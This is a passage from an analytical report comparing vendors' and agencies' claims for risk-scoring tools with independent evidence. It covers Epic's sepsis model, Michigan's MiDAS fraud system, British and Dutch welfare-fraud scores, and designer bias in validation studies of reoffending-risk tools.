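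| Where | Visits | Version 2 AUC | Version 1 AUC, same patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emergency department (2025) | 35,076 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Four health systems (2026) | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Mass General Brigham, nine hospitals (2026) | 198,494 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Tufts Medicine, three hospitals (2026) | 31,951 | 0.86 | not reported |

The first row comes from Currey and Tarabichi, who also worked on the four-system study. The third comes from Dutta and colleagues, and the fourth comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026).

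Version 2 also passed the test that version 1 had failed badly in Michigan. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found little or no change when they stopped counting at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but stopping at the first lactate test lowered their AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The new model's accuracy may therefore still depend partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

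The jump from 0.63 to almost 0.90 exaggerates the improvement, because the newer studies include people who visited an emergency department and went home, and it is easy to rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from there. The four-system study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises that early scores without one are unreliable. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

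At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision in the four health systems ranged from 13% to 26%, so most alerts are still false. That threshold was 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely copy the threshold another hospital uses.

Tuttle and colleagues show that the results also depend on how an evaluator handles a patient who gets a new score every 15 minutes. They first took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave the AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. But staff who see an alert don't know whether or when sepsis will begin, so the researchers then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true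 one.

Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a few hours after dismissing it. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

The Tufts results are the worst for version 2 and may not be typical. Tufts used the model as Epic supplies it, while the four health systems and Mass General Brigham had retrained it on their own patients. In their versions of the score-by-score test, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86. Even so, staff in the four systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

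The new outcome label still has part of the old problem. Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, counts an infection as suspected only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom every doctor missed still doesn't count as a case. The label may also date the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In the four health systems, the median warning ranged from about 2 to 10 hours before that onset, so many "early" alerts would have come after these clinicians wanted to start treatment.

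None of the four studies of version 2 tested whether its alerts help patients. Some evidence suggests that sepsis alerts in general can help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients. A sepsis flag in the record system, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the intervention group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so the flag may account for only part of the improvement. Dutta and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that the clinical impact of version 2 still needed study.

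Many hospitals have not switched to version 2, the better model. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2, and that more than 100 were still using version 1.

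## Michigan's automated detection of unemployment fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find people guilty of fraud, fine them and intercept their tax refunds before any employee had looked at the case. Officials said that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud. When the agency later reviewed the fraud findings that MiDAS had made without employee involvement, it reversed 85% of them.

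MiDAS was closer to a set of fixed rules than to a risk score. It didn't rank people or estimate probabilities, so it has no AUC. But like vendors of risk scores, the agency claimed that its system could detect what it was looking for, and others could check each fraud finding. The system's precision is the share of findings that were confirmed. Michigan didn't require anyone to investigate before a penalty went out, whereas some welfare agencies use fraud scores only to choose whom to investigate.

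### From a mismatch to a penalty

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". According to the ruling, the software compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had reported and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two didn't match. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14.

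Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no means of judging it. If a person did not reply, the software recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. If they did reply, certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even when they had also indicated that any false information was unintentional. One of the questions, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (2016), was whether the person had applied for benefits because they needed the money.

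The software usually made its findings at night. It then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a bill for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then arranged to seize their federal and state tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

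Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She was no longer claiming benefits and had stopped reading the agency's messages. Because she did not reply, the agency, using MiDAS, found a year later that she had committed fraud. It billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

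Many others were even less likely to see a questionnaire. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* reports that the system reviewed claims from as far back as 2007, so it sent some letters to addresses that people had left years earlier.

### Counting accusations as detections

The agency soon called MiDAS a huge success. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency said the project had come in on time and under budget and had found fraud that the agency previously missed. The system had cost about $44 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. The agency expected it to replace more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold.

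Some of this may have been true, since a computer can process claims faster and more cheaply than 400 people. But the claim about fraud relied on counting accusations as detections. If the software records a finding of fraud whenever someone fails to answer a letter, the number of findings will rise whether or not those people did anything wrong.

Penalty income has the same defect. Software that accused claimants at random would also have raised it, as long as enough of them paid, and would have looked like an effective fraud detector on a balance sheet. With a fourfold penalty, an honest mistake that led to a $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 bill. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance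 the state budget.

The fund is also a poor measure of wrongful accusations. The state later refunded about $20.8 million to people after reversing the findings against them, but this was a small part of the increase. Much of the rest presumably came from findings it upheld.

The later review also allows a rough check of the claim that MiDAS found more fraud. The agency upheld about 30% of the findings it re-examined. If findings rose fivefold and 30% were right, the agency caught about 1.5 times as much fraud as before, assuming all its earlier findings were correct. Part of that increase would come from searching several years of old claims together, which an agency can do only once.

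### What the checks found

Administrative law judges, who did not work for the agency, provided the first outside check when they heard claimants' appeals. The state's Auditor General counted the results in a February 2016 audit of MiDAS. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, judges affirmed 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%.

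It doesn't follow that 92% of all the findings were wrong, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, and a modified finding may still be partly right. The judges also affirmed only 21% of the agency's decisions in cases that didn't involve fraud, so its decisions fared badly on appeal in general, though worse when it alleged fraud.

A second audit, in April 2016, examined how the agency treated claimants. The Detroit Free Press reports that the auditors found the agency had made accusations too vague to defend against and kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned as undeliverable. The agency agreed with the findings and said it had made changes.

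The agency then re-examined individual cases, at first with the US Department of Labor. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), by the end of 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud. It found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, which is the source of the widely quoted 93% error rate.

The 93% figure covers only the first batch. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a release from the unemployment agency's parent department, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gives the results for all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The total of 43,928 reversals comes from MIRS, a Michigan news service.

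| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, as the agency's descriptions suggest, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining findings that the software had made alone. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, a law professor's case study, applies the 93% figure to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which makes the system look even worse than it was.

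A reversed fraud finding also doesn't always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of these claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. This distinction would not have helped claimants facing a fourfold penalty for fraud, but it would have mattered to an agency deciding whether to repair the system or scrap it.

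The agency was also reviewing its own decisions. It had little reason to exaggerate its errors, so this embarrassing result is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that staff caught some mistakes, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start, and some staff involvement was slight. Hyon Pak, another of the five claimants, answered the agency's questionnaires by hand in 2012. More than two years later, an employee typed his answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases. About four hours after that, the software moved the cases from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". Employees who made the decision themselves applied the same rules as the software, so their involvement did not necessarily mean that they used their own judgment.

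None of these checks covered the claims that MiDAS had let through. They measure its precision but don't show how much fraud it missed.

### Why so many findings were wrong

State officials never fully explained the failure, but their own reviews, the judges' decisions and the court records point to several causes.

Employers often reported wages to the agency as a total for the whole quarter, while claimants reported their earnings for much shorter periods. Under one rule, the agency sometimes spread the quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for seven weeks, loses her job and truthfully reports no wages for the remaining six. Her employer reports $9,100 for the quarter, which averages $700 a week, so she appears to have hidden $700 in every week for which she claimed benefits.

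Something similar seems to have happened to Khadija Cole, another of the five. The agency's notice listed her wages as $733.45 for each of 13 consecutive weeks.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had some involvement. Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of them. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging as evidence that someone worked in a particular week, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many would not do. Some of these reversals therefore reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which it could have done before accusing anyone. In 5%, there had been no overpayment.

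MiDAS also lacked some of the records it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted data when it moved files from the old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly told the agency that he quit his job, and the agency denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS still issued a fraud finding against him, apparently because it couldn't access his report. In April 2014 a judge dismissed the finding, and the agency's representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud.

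MiDAS also couldn't read newer documents that claimants had faxed or posted, because staff scanned them into a separate filing system. A claimant who answered the questionnaire on time could still get a fraud finding for not responding. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that the data import had failed, and the records don't show how many findings it affected.

FAST Enterprises, one of two contractors that worked closely on the system, supplied its off-the-shelf software, GenTax, adapted it for Michigan and trained the agency's employees. Its contract also made it responsible for the templates of questionnaires and notices, although agency witnesses testified that no contractor had chosen their wording. The agency wrote the rules that decided what counted as fraud. Kohl reports that the vendor said the system had worked as the state intended, and that the state asked for it to be turned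 off only when it became "a big enough issue in the papers". Even if that is accurate, software that follows its specification can still be wrong about who committed fraud.

CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, helped the agency write its request for bids, managed the project and advised on how to catch more fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, CSG recommended averaging wages when an employer didn't respond and the claimant had no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

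CSG proposed that MiDAS suggest a decision and that an examiner review it. It also wanted a questionnaire making clear that the inquiry was about fraud. The agency instead introduced a form that gave less information than the old one and omitted its warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

In its later reports to the state, from May and September 2014, CSG mostly praised the system's efficiency, but it mentioned that staff were struggling with converted records and that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS". The judges' decisions from the same months showed how those problems were affecting claimants. The agency kept issuing automatic findings for about another year.

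### Refunds, lawsuits and a new system

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based only on mismatches a computer had identified. In January 2017 a federal judge approved a settlement of a separate lawsuit, under which the state halted collections until staff had reviewed each case (Associated Press, 2017). By then the agency was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%.

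Grant Bauserman and other claimants had filed a class action against the agency in state court in 2015. The state argued that the system had worked as it should, because Bauserman had appealed and got his money back. An appeals court dismissed the suit in 2017 for missing a deadline, but the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024.

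About 3,000 people shared the settlement, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). They received an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees, more than the agency had taken from them. But the agency had reversed nearly 44,000 fraud findings. The judge who approved the settlement congratulated the lawyers on winning 100% or more for the people they could represent, "given the limitations" set by the Michigan Supreme Court, as quoted in *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024). Kohl wrote after the settlement that the agency was still taking wages from some wrongly accused people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

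The five claimants sued agency officials and the contractors in federal court. Their suit originally also named SAS Institute, an analytics software company. FAST and CSG argued that the agency alone was responsible. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let the case continue because FAST had built the system and CSG had managed the project, not just advised on it. The court did not decide whether either company was liable. The dispute was before a federal appeals court again in 2023.

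Michigan hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement at an estimated cost of $78 million. The state expected it in 2025, but it launched on November 9, 2026, under the name MiUI, according to the Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). The agency had to move its old records again and closed for a week to do it, Briscoe reported in *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (2026). The agency warned that the change might trigger notices about late paperwork to some people. It asked them to answer any questionnaire promptly and said it would review each situation individually this time.

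## Welfare-fraud scores in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam have all scored people on benefits to decide whom to investigate. A high score led only to a check by staff, whereas Michigan's system made fraud findings automatically. The British score turned up errors about half as often in national use as in its pilot. Rotterdam measured its own score and found it only somewhat better than picking names at random. Amsterdam's score beat caseworkers in internal tests but not on live applications, and the city stopped using it.

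### Two in three, then one in three

Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Local councils run it, and DWP sends each council a monthly file that ranks its claims by risk score. Councils then review the claims with the highest scores, rechecking all the details against the latest evidence.

The score estimates the chance that a claimant's entitlement has changed, not the chance of fraud. Someone whose adult son has moved out, for example, may have forgotten to report it. DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers to councils' questions, describes equations that predict whether a claimant's benefit will stop or fall. Their inputs include the claimant's age, gender, savings, income, household and type of tenancy.

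DWP tried out the score with 16 councils in 2019. DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), the circular that announced the wider programme, reports that 64% of reviews of high-risk claims led to a change in entitlement, compared with 22% for medium-risk claims. DWP concluded that the model was "a good predictor" and offered councils money to take part. According to DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 1/2021* (2021), 266 councils joined. DWP's *S8/2020 Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative funding* (2020) set them a target of 200,000 full reviews for the first year.

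Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, later obtained DWP data covering three years of national use. According to the group's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), about one in three people reviewed had been getting the wrong amount, compared with two in three in the pilot. Reviews of 200,000 people found nothing wrong and cost councils about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 per person.

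The group also wrote that "hundreds of thousands of innocent people" go through these reviews every year, but its own figures imply about 67,000. According to those figures, reviews found no error for 200,000 people over three years, or two-thirds of those reviewed, which implies that councils carried out about 300,000 reviews in total.

Even one in three may be too high, because DWP lets councils count a review as successful if the claimant doesn't reply and then loses the benefit. Some of these people were probably getting the right amount and never sent back the form. Test Valley Borough Council in southern England gives claimants one month to complete the review before it suspends their claim, according to its notice *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*. The programme was still running there in 2026/27, when DWP asked the council to review only claimants of pension age.

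An error rate of one in three among high-risk claims is far below what DWP told councils to expect, but the score could still be useful. If only one Housing Benefit claim in ten were wrong, reviewing high-risk claims would find errors more than three times as often as reviewing claims at random. The published pilot results compare high-risk claims only with medium-risk ones and include no random sample, so they can't be used to calculate how much better the score does than random selection.

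### Why a pilot's rate can fall

DWP's guidance to councils suggests several possible causes. One is that reviews are supposed to find changes that claimants have not reported, but the model estimates the chance of any reduction, including those the council would have learned about anyway. People in supported housing, who receive care or supervision with their accommodation, are two to three times as likely as others to have their benefit stop. They also tend to receive large amounts, so they get high scores. But if the housing provider tells the council whenever someone moves out, there is little left for a review to find. Councils complained to DWP that many of their high-risk cases were of this kind, and DWP gave them some discretion to skip such cases.

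The model also takes no account of recent reviews, so a claim that a council has just checked can appear near the top of the next month's file. DWP advised that reviewing such a claim again after a month or two would "almost certainly" not be worthwhile. Even with longer gaps, a first round of reviews tends to find more errors than later rounds because errors have built up over years. Suppose one in ten correct claims goes wrong each year and nobody fixes the errors. After five years, 41% of claims contain an error (1 − 0.9⁵). If a council corrects them all and reviews the claims again a year later, it will find errors in 10%, even though the model is as good as before.

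Expanding a programme can have the same effect by taking reviewers further down the ranking. DWP told councils with too few high-risk cases to move on to the next highest scores. At the pilot's rates, a group of claims made up of 27% high-risk and 73% medium-risk cases would produce the one in three seen in national use:

0.27 × 64% + 0.73 × 22% ≈ 33%

The pandemic made some kinds of review impossible, and DWP's *A5/2022* (2022) reports that the number of participating councils fell to 239 in the second year. Claimants were also moving to Universal Credit, which is replacing several older benefits, so the mix of people left on Housing Benefit had changed since 2019.

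Telling these causes apart would require review results broken down by score and by the time since each claim's last review. This would be worth doing because the remedies differ. A council can fix the problem of repeat reviews by waiting longer between them, while a model that predicts the wrong event needs a new outcome label.

### DWP's newer models

*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that the Department for Work and Pensions had one machine-learning model in use and four others in development and testing. The model in use scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment.

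DWP compared this model with a randomised control group, a better test than the one it had published for Housing Benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, DWP found that the model was around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, but this is still DWP's own figure. In July 2025, DWP published a detailed fairness analysis for the first time. DWP had found that the model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals for review, and that these people were more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims. It decided that using the model was still reasonable and proportionate, and said it would try to improve it.

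In Targeted Case Review, a separate DWP programme, about 6,000 staff check existing Universal Credit claims. In 2024–25 they found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed, a smaller share than DWP had expected. But the National Audit Office also reports that the programme saved an estimated £581 million over three years, 11% more than expected, so the hit rate alone is not enough to judge it.

### Rotterdam learned from the people it had suspected

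From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some investigations only involved checking documents, but in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

The consulting firm Accenture helped to build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. According to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder that republished a 2023 investigation by WIRED and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Accenture had praised the system's "sophisticated data-driven approach" as an example to other cities. This praise is too vague to test. The useful evidence is in the city's performance reports, which Lighthouse Reports obtained along with the model.

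The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, labelling each case "fraud" or "no fraud" and counting unintentional violations as fraud. The model used 500 gradient-boosted trees, the same method as version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, to turn 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs included caseworkers' opinions of a person, such as comments on physical appearance.

The people in the training data weren't typical of those the model would score. Some had been checked at random, but others had been investigated because of anonymous tips or as part of themed investigations, such as checks on young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city chose at random. A model trained on such data can learn whom informants and officials tend to suspect. Only 52 people in the training data,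 or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of the city's recipients. Yet age had by far the largest influence on the score, and being young raised it.

Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, gave an early warning about the welfare-fraud model but published no test of the model's accuracy. Its report *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology", 2021) found that inputs such as low literacy could act as proxies and lead to biased results, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations and put the model on hold in mid-2021. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, the office was much milder about Rotterdam's algorithms in a later follow-up.

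Internal documents put the model's accuracy at only 50% better than random selection. If this means that the people it picked had broken a rule 1.5 times as often as average, and the same advantage held among all recipients, the results for 1,000 investigations would look like this:

| | Violations found | Investigations that found none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people chosen at random | 210 | 790 |
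| 1,000 people chosen by the model | 315 | 685 |

The model would then have found 105 more violations a year than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the result "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the curve was close to the line that guessing would produce.

Lighthouse Reports then tested how personal characteristics affected the scores. The reporters made copies of the training data that differed only in one characteristic, such as listing everyone as a woman in one copy and as a man in another, and ran each copy through the model. The model flagged people about 1.25 times as often when the records listed them as women rather than men, and about 2.2 times as often with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. When the reporters changed many characteristics at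 once, the model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

These comparisons show how the model treated such characteristics, but not whether the resulting suspicion was mistaken. Rotterdam had withheld the fraud labels, so the reporters couldn't check whether women had broken the rules as often as men with the same score. Some of the artificial people may have had combinations of traits that rarely occur. The reporters had the version from 2020–21, and the city had by then been developing the model without Accenture for years, so the firm can't be blamed for all its weaknesses.

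Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model. It conceded that such a model could never be entirely free of bias, and that the language inputs had been an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular age, gender or district, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

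In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that reading the Rotterdam model's input categories against the history of Dutch welfare policy would have been enough to reveal its biases before launch. They say that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the journalists' report, but the city had suspended it in 2021.

### Amsterdam tested its own claim

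Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid a scandal like the one in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The model would select new welfare applications for investigation, as caseworkers were already doing. The city wanted it to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, find a higher proportion of faulty applications and treat vulnerable groups fairly. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

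The design was much more restrained than Rotterdam's. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefit applications, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city's advisers disagreed about whether to go ahead. The consulting firm Deloitte and the data protection officer approved of the project. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some of the inputs, but in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the project. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

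To test for bias, the city first had to decide what to count. It chose the share of each group whom the model wrongly flagged:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model's results on the city's measure of bias were 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. Another measure showed bias in the opposite direction, since 33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of those on Dutch applicants. Fairness measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute. The city preferred its own measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

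Investigators had also rechecked applications from 2021 and 2022 that the first model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured its caseworkers' mistakes too, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. It found that caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western nationals whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western nationals whose applications had not, and less weight to the other two groups. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

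The city then tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

| Test | Groups wrongly flagged more often | Compared with caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch applicants (by 30%), men (by 14%) | More biased against vulnerable groups |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Dutch and non-Dutch about equal | 20% more accurate |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch applicants, women (by 22%) | More people flagged, no better at finding faulty applications |

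Accounts differ on how direct the last comparison was. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

The extra flags have a fairly simple explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. In data where half the cases are positive, that score means a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation. If only 7% of real applications do, the same evidence gives a chance of about 9%:

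odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096, or a probability of 0.096 ÷ 1.096 ≈ 9%

Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but some of it may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

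The project team wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Of the deployers in these cases, Amsterdam handled its pilot best. It set out what the model had to achieve, tested it in conditions where it could fail, and abandoned it when it failed. But that decision returned applications to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

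Amsterdam has not fully corrected the public record on Smart Check. Its entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. But the entry, last updated in September 2025, still states that the model can judge which applications deserve investigation "better than a staff member". The city wrote that before the pilot, in which the model did no better than staff.

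### What outsiders got to see

| | Model | Records of individuals | Results of investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Housing Benefit | Inputs and a general description | None | Overall totals |
| Rotterdam | Trained model and source code | Training data, released by accident | Internal performance reports only |
| Amsterdam | Several versions of the model, with code | None | Correct and incorrect flags, counted by group |

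Rotterdam handed over more than any of the dozens of other cities that Lighthouse Reports contacted, and the process took nearly two years. The city had meant to keep the training data private. It sent charts summarising each input, but the reporters found real records, without names, in the code that drew the charts. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most local governments are less forthcoming.

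Amsterdam let outsiders test the model's outcomes without breaking privacy law. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and returned only totals. The reporters used these totals to calculate error rates for groups the city had not examined. They found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and that reweighting had widened this gap. The city replied that it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

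Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city not to send back false numbers. It saw no sign that the city had done so, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But officials could not reproduce their own split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those the city had published.

The results of investigations mattered more than the model itself for checking whether a score works. Big Brother Watch could show from totals alone that the Housing Benefit pilot's hit rate had not lasted. Lighthouse Reports had Rotterdam's complete model and could establish why a particular person scored highly, but it had to rely on the city's account of how often the high scorers had broken the rules.

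## How common the gap is, and tools whose claims held up

The best-known failures are a biased sample of risk scores. Michigan's fraud system became famous because it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. Reporters have less reason to write about a hospital alert that works about as well as its vendor claimed. Judging vendors by the famous cases therefore makes their claims look less reliable than they are.

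There is also a bias in the other direction, because a score that nobody tests can't become a known failure. *External validation, impact assessment* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) surveyed researchers who had published medical prediction models. Seventeen of the models were in use with patients, but only four of those had been externally validated, and none had been studied to see whether using it helped anyone. The survey was small, and most of the researchers didn't reply.

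To learn how common the gap is, it is better to collect every test of a whole class of tools, including tests with unremarkable results. Researchers have done this in criminal justice and medicine, which both have many published validation studies.

### Designers get better results

In 2013 Singh, Grann and Fazel measured the authorship effect, the tendency of a tool's designers to report better results for it than independent researchers do. They examined nine widely used tools for predicting violence and other reoffending, mostly checklists that a psychologist or probation officer fills in. They found 251 eligible studies and obtained the necessary counts for 83, which covered 104 samples and 30,165 people. Only 12 of the samples came from studies that a designer of the tool wrote or co-wrote.

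Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = (TP ÷ FN) ÷ (FP ÷ TN)

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that a tool flags someone who reoffends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A tool that does no better than chance scores 1. Studies by the tools' designers averaged 6.22 (95% range 4.68 to 8.26), and independent studies averaged 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88).

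A ratio twice as high doesn't mean that the tool catches twice as many people. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of those who don't reoffend, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 6.22 gives odds of 1.56 for those who do reoffend, or a sensitivity of 61%. Multiplying by 3.08 gives 0.77, or 44%. In the pooled samples 31% of people reoffended, so 1,000 people would divide like this:

| | Designers' studies | Independent studies |
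|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged, out of 310 | 189 | 135 |
| Other people flagged, out of 690 | 138 | 138 |
| Precision | 58% | 49% |

If the odds ratio were the same at every threshold, the two results would correspond to AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.68. That is a bigger gap than any outsider found for COMPAS.

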